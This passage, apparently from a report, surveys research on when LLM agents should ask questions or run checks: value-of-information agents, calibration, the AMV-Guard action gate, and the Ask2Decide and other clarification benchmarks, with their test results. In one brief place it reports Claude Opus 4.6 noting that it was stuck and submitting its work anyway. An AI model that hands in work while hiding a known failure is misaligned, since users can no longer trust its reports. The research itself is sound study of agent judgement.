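Suppose the backup check costs 10. With the right inputs it is worth 43.1, but an agent that puts the chance of an incomplete backup at 1% instead of 5% values it at only 8.6 and skips it. The agent also skips the check if it has the right probability but puts the loss at 100 instead of 1,000. Migrating with a bad backup then seems worth 138 − 100 = 38, which still beats waiting, so the check seems worthless. Overestimating the loss does less harm here. If the agent puts the loss at 10,000, it would wait without the check, so it values the check at 0.95 × 138, or about 131, and still runs it.

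### Asking only when the answer is worth the cost

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a language model's probabilities to calculate the value of asking the user a question. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then drafts a few questions, each with a short list of possible answers, and predicts how likely each answer would be if the user wanted each of those things. For each answer, it re-estimates the probabilities of what the user wants as if the user had given that answer. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected value of information, then subtracts a penalty for asking it. The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

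The experiments covered four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals a player had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases from a patient's answers, predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, and buy a product for a shopper who had left out details such as size or colour. It ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025 and well behind current models.

The designers valued a correct animal at 1 and a correct diagnosis at 10, and set a fixed penalty for each question. In one pair of games with a penalty of 0.05, the agent stopped after eight questions about an animal and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. In the diagnosis game, its confidence in irritable bowel syndrome reached 90% after nine questions. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there with the wrong answer. This agent continued because another question still had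 an estimated value of 0.70, and it changed its diagnosis to constipation.

Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four other methods: asking no questions, asking a fixed number, letting the model judge when to stop, and stopping once confidence reached a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used whichever turned out best in the results. They report that their untuned agent matched or beat the best of the other methods in 18 of 20 conditions.

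The 18 matches apparently include some near misses. The combined score for animals and diseases works out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the cost of the questions. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the agent scored 14.14, while a fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and ten per diagnosis scored 14.40. On the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, the agent scored 0.52, while asking nothing scored 0.54.

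A more informative failure occurred when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05, the agent scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best rival, its largest lead. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, although it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where the stakes were ten times as high.

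### Knowing the odds and using them

An agent can choose its checks badly because its probabilities are wrong or because it reasons badly from good ones. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, separated these causes with a variant of Weitzman's box problem. Exactly one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can pick a box, which ends the game, or check one to see whether the prize is there. Each check multiplies the prize's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2, the prize is worth 0.2 after one check and 0.04 after two.

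The best policy considers only the most likely box. If q is its probability, then

value of picking it now = q

value of checking it first = γ × (q + (1 − q)V),

where V is the value of the best play with the remaining boxes if this one is empty. The agent should do whichever is worth more.

Suppose the probabilities are 68%, 28% and 4%, and γ is 0.2. If the agent checked the first box and found it empty, the second would have a 0.28/0.32 = 87.5% chance of containing the prize. Checking the first box therefore has an expected value of 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) ≈ 0.19. Picking that box without checking has an expected value of 0.68, so the agent should pick it immediately. If γ is 0.9, the expected value of checking rises to about 0.86, and the agent should check first.

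Ding and colleagues also give a simpler rule, to pick the box when q is greater than γ. The rule is exact for two boxes, but with three it can lead the agent to make a check that isn't worthwhile. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and a γ of 0.55, an agent following this rule would check, even though checking is worth 0.44 and picking is worth 0.50.

The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of 100 games when its instructions stated the probabilities and it could reason before answering. When it had the probabilities but could not reason first, it followed the policy in 20% of games. Without the probabilities it did so in 23%, but this comparison is less fair because nobody could work out the best policy without them. A small model can therefore do this calculation if it is given the probabilities and has time to reason.

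### Correcting overconfidence

The numbers are harder to get from the model itself. In Ding and colleagues' second task, Qwen3-8B answered factual questions, many about obscure subjects. It could answer from memory or retrieve a document first, but retrieval reduced the reward for a correct answer. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to know the answer already.

The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618, meaning that it differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 62 percentage points on average. The model answered only about 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so most of this error must have been overconfidence.

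Ding and colleagues corrected the model's confidence with isotonic regression, which replaces each level of stated confidence with the past success rate at that level and never reverses the order of two levels. If the model had been right 30% of the time when it claimed 90%, the program would treat a claim of 90% as 30%. This reduced the calibration error to 0.029.

Decisions improved much less. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 when the model received the rescaled probabilities. Always retrieving earned 0.213, and never retrieving earned 0.226.

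A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. A program that gave every question a 23% chance of a correct answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities wouldn't help the agent choose which questions to look up. Rescaling corrects the level of the model's confidence, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both.

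In the third task, which was closer to office work, the agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing its exact format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the columns. It could test each property of the format or just run its code to see if it worked, and the relative penalty for the two varied. The file's name gave clues to the format, and Ding and colleagues trained a tiny separate model to turn those clues into probabilities, which they gave to the agent.

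They also trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts. The agent trained without explicit probabilities learned to run a test before its first attempt at the code in every task, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty than a test. It had seen the same file names and formats as the tiny model, but it did not learn to adapt its testing to the probabilities. An agent trained with the probabilities in its instructions did adapt, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent trained without them. The difference was statistically significant only when the penalty for running the code was no larger than for a test. When it was larger, testing first was already close to the right policy.

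Bad probabilities reduced the agent's reward. In this comparison, it earned 0.269 with the tiny model's estimates, 0.251 with equal probabilities for every format, and 0.203 when Ding and colleagues gave it 95% confidence in wrong formats. An agent that can't get a trustworthy estimate is better off using equal probabilities than a confident guess.

### When to proceed, check or decline

In the tasks so far, the agent eventually had to commit to an answer, but an agent about to send a parcel can also decline to send it. AMV-Guard, which Wang and colleagues built around their example of a stored address, chooses between proceeding, checking and declining.

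They prove that as the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check, even though the agent's belief stays the same. For example, suppose again that the stored address has a 28% chance of being wrong. Holding the parcel back costs 50. Asking somebody to confirm the address costs 5, and the reply is right 90% of the time, whether or not the address is correct.

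The reply confirms the address with probability 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.676. After a confirmation, the chance that the address is wrong is 0.028/0.676, or about 4.1%. After a reply that rejects the address, it is 0.252/0.324, or about 78%.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Expected cost of sending at once | Expected cost of asking first | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 50 |
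| 500 | 140 | 35.2 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 560 | 55 | 50 |

The agent would send the cheap parcel whatever the reply, so asking only adds 5 to the cost. It would send the parcel worth 500 only after a confirmation, which costs 5 + 0.028 × 500 + 0.324 × 50 = 35.2, the lowest in the row. For the parcel worth 2,000, even a confirmation leaves an expected loss of about 83, more than the 50 it costs to hold the parcel back. No reply would lead the agent to send it, so the agent shouldn't pay to ask. Asking is the best of the three choices when the loss is between about 84 and 1,029.

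The upper boundary exists only because the reply can be wrong. If the reply were always right, asking would cost an expected 5 + 0.28 × 50 = 19 for any expensive parcel, and the agent should ask however large the loss. This qualifies the fixed rule of always checking before a dangerous action, because not acting may be safer when the only available check is unreliable.

### How AMV-Guard gets its inputs

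AMV-Guard examines each action that would change something, just before the agent carries it out. A language model and a set of rules about the tools independently propose the premises on which the action rests. A statistical model trained on past cases then estimates the chance that each memory behind those premises is wrong, using the memory's age, source and recorded confidence, and any conflicting records. The program combines these estimates with the possible losses to calculate which check, if any, is worth making. It recalculates after each check and blocks the action if the remaining risk is too high.

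AMV-Guard's results depended heavily on its statistical model. When Wang and colleagues directly used the recorded confidence, which came partly from the language model and partly from the stored memories, AMV-Guard made no checks and approved 99% of the actions. In that test, 66% of all cases ended in a harmful action. With the full statistical model, it approved all the safe actions and no harmful ones. Training the model on a tenth of the data was enough to cut harmful cases to 3.4% of the total, but AMV-Guard then blocked 14% of the safe actions.

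The list of premises was less dependable, and a calculation can't show that a premise is worth checking if the list omits it. The system found 92 to 96% of the critical premises for unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar kinds of data and loosely worded requests. It let harmful actions through in 8 to 15% of those cases, compared with none for familiar tools.

### Results in two simulated environments

The main tests used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which an agent sends messages and changes settings, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the language model. The experimenters changed some facts after the agent had stored them, and made some checks unreliable or unavailable. They also ran 100 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation with many apps, once with correct memories and once with stale ones.

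One comparison method, "AMV-Static", used the same probabilities, losses and checks as AMV-Guard but chose in advance which checks to run. Another was an adapted version of EnvProbe. In the table, the share of harmful cases covers only cases that the gate could judge.

| Method | ToolSandbox: harmful cases | Cost of checks | Tasks completed | AppWorld: harmful cases | Cost of checks | Tasks completed |
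|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| EnvProbe | 49.0% | 2.02 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 2.98 | 23.0% |
| AMV-Static | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

In ToolSandbox, an agent that checked everything still let harmful actions through in almost a quarter of cases, because some checks gave wrong answers and the agent didn't account for the remaining uncertainty. In AppWorld, it prevented the most harm but carried out only 55% of the safe actions and completed less than a third as many tasks as an agent that checked nothing.

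Wang and colleagues also built 2,000 cases with more premises and a wider range of costs. They scored each method by its losses plus the weighted cost of its checks, so lower scores were better. Checking everything scored 0.89, worse than the 0.68 for checking nothing. A version of AMV-Guard scored 0.42.

In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than AMV-Static and was just as safe. Both methods had the same inputs, so the saving comes from choosing each check based on the last result and doesn't show that the inputs were good. The saving was 42.3% with another language model and 58.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the agent completed 70.2% of the tasks instead of 74.8%.

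Wang and colleagues found no harmful cases among actions that failed because a premise was false. When they also counted errors in the agent's own plans, 7.0% of the runs caused harm.

The experiments also provide part of the answer to the earlier question about lookahead. On the development tasks, a version of AMV-Guard that valued checks only one at a time approved 17% of the safe actions. A version that could also value checks in pairs approved all of them, and neither version approved any harmful actions. Before sending a message, for example, checking the phone number may be worthwhile only if the agent also checks the mobile connection, as with the two settings that had to match. The first version couldn't value such pairs, so it made hardly any checks and declined most of the safe actions. The average cost of checks rose from 0.06 in the first version to 1.21 in the second, and nearly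 all of that increase was needed to approve safe actions.

AppWorld was a weaker test of the whole system. Wang and colleagues combined all the premises of each action into one and supplied a single check for it, so the language model didn't have to find premises and the program didn't have to choose between checks. Even so, AMV-Guard had some harmful cases, whereas before it had none. It spent 21% less on checks than AMV-Static but completed slightly fewer tasks. With only 100 tasks, these small differences could be due to chance.

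### Noticing that a loss is missing

The language model in these three systems didn't have to decide how bad a mistake would be. A model that has to find the losses itself must first detect when they are missing.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this with simple choices. In one case, an adviser must decide whether to give academic support to a struggling student. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is worthwhile when the chance of dropping out is at least

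100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%.

In half of the cases, the experimenters replaced one or both costs, each with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one stating how many minutes the support takes. If either cost is missing, there is no threshold, so no probability can settle the choice. The model had to report any missing costs and make a decision only when it had both.

Six small open models identified the situation correctly in only 11 to 43% of cases when they had to answer immediately. Always answering that there was enough information would have been correct half the time. Reasoning first and seeing a worked example each helped the larger models, but no model exceeded 87%.

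The models also made mistakes when they had both costs. When answering immediately, they chose an action that contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases. Adding the costs to unchanged evidence also shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. An agent that does this confuses how likely a loss is with how much it matters, and can count the stakes twice.

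Training reduced these problems. Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own earlier probabilities and the actions that followed from them. They also trained separate versions on a mix of complete and incomplete cases. One of these versions correctly identified whether a case was complete 85% of the time, and the other five did so at least 93% of the time. But models trained to spot missing losses still chose the wrong action in 12 to 27% of complete cases. For five of the six models, the best arrangement used one trained version to find gaps and another to make the decision, and it handled 88 to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

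The training taught the models to be consistent, but their probabilities could still be wrong. All six had at most 12 billion parameters, and Yamin and colleagues cite evaluations in which frontier models were imperfect but fairly coherent. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the question listed the possible gaps and an LLM agent preparing a migration gets no such list.

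### Can a model estimate the losses?

One way to get losses from a language model is to ask it for comparisons. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, showed language models four questions at a time and asked for which ones a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences. They used a statistical method to turn many such comparisons into a loss for each of 15,000 questions, and checked a selection against human judgements.

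Comparing losses is probably easier than estimating them in money, but it isn't enough for choosing checks. An agent that knows only that losing the database is worse than losing a log file can't tell whether either loss justifies ten minutes of a colleague's time. Somebody has to put the losses and the time or money spent on checks on the same scale.

More capable models did not always handle the stakes better. Lei and colleagues scored 20 models from 0 to 1 on their decisions to answer or decline, with larger penalties for more serious errors. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, but their scores were almost equal, at 0.730 and 0.735. GPT-5.6 Sol more often answered questions it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score, 0.823, and answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly. These models answered without extended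 reasoning. When four models could reason first, all four answered more questions correctly, but only one model's score clearly improved, and another's fell.

Designers can also work out which losses a model's choices imply. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency medicine. The model estimates the chance that a patient needs emergency care and separately decides whether to refer the patient. If it refers everyone with at least a 10% chance, its choices imply that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly compares the medical decisions models make with and without a stated set of losses.

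This would let a company discover that its agent treats a lost database as only slightly worse than a late migration. The company would still have to decide what the ratio should be, which partly depends on what it cares about, such as how much it minds disappointing a customer. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing any losses set by hand, because a mistake in them can shift the boundary between proceeding and declining without anyone noticing.

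### What the designers supplied

The good results above came from systems in which people had already done much of the work.

| System | What the language model estimated | What the designers supplied or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' agent | Probabilities, likely answers | Possible goals and actions, rewards, cost of a question |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | Its own confidence | Rescaling from past results, probabilities for file formats, list of checks and their costs |
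| AMV-Guard | Candidate premises, some of the confidence scores | Rules about tools, training cases, types of loss, list of checks with their costs and reliability |

The reliability of a check is easy to overlook. In the parcel example, suppose an agent's probabilities and losses are otherwise correct, but it believes that the reply about the address is always right, when it is right only 90% of the time. It will ask about the parcel worth 2,000 and send it after a confirmation. The true expected cost of this plan is 5 + 0.028 × 2,000 + 0.324 × 50 = 77.2, which is more than the cost of 50 for holding the parcel back.

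Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, left less for the designers to supply. In their system, REVOIR, the language model lists what the user might mean, weights each possibility, drafts the questions and scores how well each action would satisfy each meaning. The user sets only how much drawbacks count, such as the effort of answering a question.

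On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often estimated that acting first and accepting a correction was as good as asking. So a language model can estimate the value of outcomes as well as their probabilities, at least when that value depends only on a user's preferences. However, other language models played the users, and no mistake in these tasks could destroy anything, so a model that judges the outcomes of household chores well may still misjudge the loss from a deleted database.

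A fuller test would replace the designers' inputs one at a time. Experimenters could start with a system like AMV-Guard and have the language model supply the losses, the complete list of premises or the reliability of each check. They would also test a version in which the model supplies all three, because errors in different inputs might compound. For each version, they would measure regret, which is how much worse the agent's plan turns out than the best plan for the true facts. If regret rose sharply only when the model supplied the losses, a company would know to specify the losses itself and leave the other inputs to the agent.

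Such a test needs tasks in which the experimenters know what each missing fact is worth and the agent doesn't. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, an optimisation program calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing each hidden fact. The agent sees only its instructions and the records, and has to work out what to ask.

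## Can LLM agents tell which missing facts would change a decision?

Before an agent can estimate the value of asking a question, it has to suspect that a fact is missing or wrong and judge whether its plan might depend on that fact. Ask2Decide, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues that includes the candy factory, is the most direct test of this judgement.

### How Ask2Decide works

The benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing delivery vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling aircraft. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a program, knows several facts about today that are missing from the request and either missing or wrong in the records. For example, a road is closed, a nurse's certificate has lapsed, or the staff follow an unwritten rule. Of the 235 hidden facts, 48% change a number in the records, so the agent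 often has to doubt a number it was given.

The operator answers only questions about specific objects. The agent can learn vehicle 1's deadline by asking when the vehicle has to be back, but it learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" The agent knows that only its first plan counts, so it should ask before it plans.

Tang and colleagues use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully described problem, to identify 131 hidden facts that are relevant to the choice of plan. Another 95 are "twins", which have the same form as a relevant fact and sound just as important, but concern a different object and leave the best plan unchanged. An agent that asks indiscriminately should learn relevant facts and twins about equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

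### Regret as a measure of relevance

The solver gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. If nobody could carry the plan out under the true facts, the loss is 1. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. For a hidden fact h,

regret = minₓ max(loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true).

An agent that hasn't asked about h must choose one plan for both cases. The regret is the most the agent could lose by following the safest plan. Decision theorists call this minimax regret, and Tang and colleagues take it from a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage.

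In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. If everything else is as recorded, the shortest plan that meets the 10:00 deadline is 35.3% longer than the shortest plan that meets the 11:40 one. A plan that misses 10:00 has a loss of 1 if the earlier deadline holds, and a plan that meets it has a loss of at least 0.353 if the later one holds, so the regret is 0.353.

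The regret also depends on what else the agent knows, so the solver calculates it twice.

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if the agent knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (twin) | 0 | 0 |

When the other facts hold, the 10:00 deadline adds only 0.7% to the shortest possible distance, while the ride limit adds 14.1%. The ride limit adds nothing on its own, so an agent that considered each fact separately would never ask about it, just as it would skip both checks in the earlier example of two settings that have to match.

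Regret also distinguishes news that would improve the decision from news that is merely bad. In the candy factory, the price of glucose syrup has a regret of 0, because correcting it lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend. An agent that knew everything except the true price of maltose would expect a profit of $5,110, when the best possible is $2,800. The regret for maltose is still only 0.093, because a cautious blend comes within 9.3% of the best profit at either price. Asking questions could not prevent most of the apparent $2,310 loss.

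This is hard to see without solving the problem. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) describes a similar benchmark with 178 hidden requirements, each graded by severity. A grader could easily call the glucose price severe because it affects profit.

Regret is convenient because it requires no probabilities. For each unknown in the migration, suppose the other assumptions hold. Not knowing about the backup has a regret of 200, because waiting could forgo a gain of 200 and migrating could lose 800. Not knowing about the report has a regret of 100, the most that migrating could lose. The log path and the speed gain have a regret of 0. Regret ranks these unknowns in the same order as expected value of information does, but, like the length of a tornado bar, it ignores how unlikely a bad backup is.

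### What four models found out

When the models had every hidden fact from the start, 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% of their first plans when they had to ask for those facts.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible first plans | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
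| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than they learned twins. The operator sometimes volunteers a fact, but the gap is about the same, at 5 to 12 points, when Tang and colleagues count only facts that a question targeted. The gap could be partly due to chance. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval is 42–63% for relevant facts and 30–53% for twins, and the intervals for the other two models overlap even more.

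The share of infeasible plans makes the models' judgement look worse than it is. Each task has about three relevant facts, and missing one can make a plan infeasible. An agent with an independent 52% chance of learning each fact would learn all three only 14% of the time.

The preference for relevant facts disappears on the 17 large tasks (those with many flights, ships or work orders) for which the solver could prove that a plan was best. GPT-6.1 Sol asked the most questions there, 11.2 per task, and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Gemini 3.8 Flash learned 31% and 33%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 26% and 27%.

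These averages imply that on the other 26 tasks, nearly all of them small, GPT-6.1 Sol learned roughly 62% of the relevant facts and 42% of the twins, so it distinguished between them to a fair degree. Perhaps a model can tell which of two vehicles is short of time but not which of several dozen flights matters.

### Why recovery hides poor asking

After a rejection, the agent could revise its plan up to twice. A rejection shows that something about today differs from the records, and often which part of the plan is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, but revising its plan lowered its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62.

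The other three models began with average losses of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. Someone who saw only the final plans would think they were equally good at asking, so Tang and colleagues score the first plan. The first plan is also the better guide for dangerous actions, because an agent that deletes the wrong volume doesn't get a second attempt.

### People as operators, and a program that imitates them

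Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants were not experts in routing or staffing, so they were shown the hidden facts and an automatic check of each plan. Of their replies to wrong plans, 43% rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. When a language model with only a simple prompt played the operator, the figure was 7%. A model prompted this way makes it easy for the agent to repair a plan without asking good questions.

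The sessions were the basis for CalOp, the simulated operator in the main test. For each reply, a program chooses a type of reaction, such as a hint or a correction, at the rates observed in people. One language model call selects the facts the agent's message is about, and another writes the reply. After a wrong plan, CalOp withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

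First plans, however, were feasible much more often when people answered. In the human sessions, 32.9% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plans were infeasible. With CalOp, 16 of 24 (67%) were infeasible, apparently on the same 22 tasks and two others. The solver also changed between the two experiments, and CalOp enforces the rule about specific questions, whereas the human participants were only told to follow it. The main results may therefore underestimate how well an agent would do with a colleague who answers questions more freely.

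### Noticing that something is missing

Other benchmarks test parts of the same skill, and some of their results are more favourable. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents either a complete description of a software problem or a shortened one. When the instructions stressed that asking was critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished the two 89% of the time. It failed to ask about 18% of the shortened descriptions and asked needlessly about 3% of the complete ones. With a neutral instruction, it failed to ask about 44% of the shortened descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

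The shortened descriptions were easy to recognise because they lacked code samples and error messages. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses gaps that are harder to spot. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five gaps, most of which become apparent only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked about roughly 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant to a gap. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps.

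On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models rely on common programming practice and guess. Noticing a gap did not always lead a model to ask about it. In 45% of one group of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training can help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for questions that targeted a gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It then found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to weigh the value of clarification, reports 84% accuracy in judging whether an instruction needs it. Agents may therefore be bad at asking questions partly because their earlier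 training rewarded finished tasks but not good questions.

How often an agent asks for information also depends on its harness, the software around the model. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents requested information at an average rate of 26.6% in one harness and 8.5–10.7% in the others. A company that tests a model in one harness can't assume that the model will ask as often in another.

### Picking the right question

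*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems that lack exactly one fact and has them pick a question from a list, so they don't have to think of one. The strongest models of early 2025 did very well on school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview was right on 98% of those problems when they were written as equations, but on only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the block-stacking problems. In some of the stacking problems, the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing fact is, so the right answer is that no question is needed.

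A model that could solve a problem could not always identify which fact was missing from it. When the researchers kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with full information, its accuracy at choosing the right question to ask hardly changed. A simple search program, by contrast, found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles. An agent that can state the problem formally, then write and run such a program, may not need to rely on its own judgement.

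*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems with up to four missing facts and to newer models, including GPT-5. On logic puzzles, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time.

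A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually getting enough information differed by at most five percentage points depending on whether the first useful question came first or second. But the models could ask up to ten questions. An agent that can make only one or two checks has less chance to recover from a wasted one.

Every missing fact in these puzzles is needed for the answer, so they can't show whether a model ignores facts that affect the situation but not the choice. Measuring information gain doesn't test this either. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) describes a version of Battleship in which people and language models ask yes-or-no questions about hidden ships. Tang and colleagues cite its finding that highly informative questions did not by themselves improve play.

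### When to stop asking

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model asks its best questions first. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write database queries from vague requests, each with about 3.6 important gaps. When told to ask two questions, it mostly asked about those gaps. When told to ask ten, it asked an average of 4.8 questions about them, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the simulated user couldn't answer. The extra questions still raised the share of correct queries from 64.9% to 88.9%.

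When left to decide for itself, the model asked an average of only 2.3 questions. When it wrote a list of questions first, it planned an average of 4.1 but asked 3.3, because it became confident after a few answers and dropped the rest. The researchers then made the software keep the list and block the final query until the model had asked or deliberately removed every question. This raised the share of important gaps it asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%. So part of the problem was that the model didn't ask questions it had already judged worth asking.

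*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, using 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. The agent questions a simulated client before it writes any software, and then takes a test on what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, and the weakest of the nine models scored 71.8%. Asking questions also led to better software. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when given the full requirements.

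These agents could ask an unlimited number of questions and were instructed to clarify critical details. The scores show that current models can interview a client thoroughly, but not that they could pick the three most important questions if the client had only five minutes.

### What would count as good judgement

Ask2Decide is the best evidence on selective asking, but it is limited. Tang and colleagues ran each of the four models once on each task. Three are "Flash" models, which companies build for speed and low cost, and none of the four is among the strongest available now. The benchmark also forbids asking whether anything unusual is happening today, which an experienced planner would probably ask first.

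The solver usually tests whether a fact matters by comparing its true value with the recorded one, but the agent doesn't know the true value when it decides what to ask. In the ride task, vehicle 2's deadline doesn't matter because it is 10:40. A 9:30 deadline might have mattered a great deal, so asking about it could be reasonable even though the benchmark counts the answer as irrelevant. Expected value of information doesn't depend on knowing the true value, because it averages over the possible answers. Even an ideal agent would therefore learn some twins, and nobody has measured how many.

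A reference agent would help to settle this. Tang and colleagues suggest one that uses the solver to rank its questions. It would have the same records as the language model, try several plausible values for each fact, and ask first about the facts that change the plan most. Human planners could also take the test, as people have so far only played the operator. If a language model limited to, say, four questions learned nearly as many relevant facts as the reference agent, including on the large tasks, that would be strong evidence of good judgement.

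The model should also ask different questions when different facts matter. Experimenters could test this by altering the passengers' bookings so that vehicle 2's deadline affects the plan and vehicle 1's doesn't, while barely changing the wording of the request. A model that judges relevance would switch to asking about vehicle 2, while one that asks about whatever usually sounds important would repeat its earlier questions.

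## Where do LLM agents spend a small checking budget?

An agent usually knows that it lacks something when it asks a person a question, but an agent that inherits a store of memories has to doubt statements that already look like answers. It can look up the sources of only a few. Without guidance, LLM agents seem to mostly check the memories that support their current plan. Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people since 1960.

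### The positive-test strategy

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "increasing even numbers" will hear yes for 8-10-12 and for every other set that fits the guess. Trying 3-5-7 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the guess and still fits the rule.

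Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues recount in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) that six of the 29 were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 were right eventually. The six averaged 1.79 tests that didn't fit their current guess for every test that did, while the others averaged 0.24.

This habit is often called confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of it is better described as a positive-test strategy, in which people test cases they expect to have the property in question. Such a test can still prove a guess wrong. If the hidden rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", someone who guessed "increasing even numbers" could have tested 2-10-40 and been told that it didn't fit the rule. The strategy works badly in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than people's initial guesses.

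Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Each played 80 games of up to 45 tests. All eleven proposed more sets that fitted their guess than sets that did not. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%.

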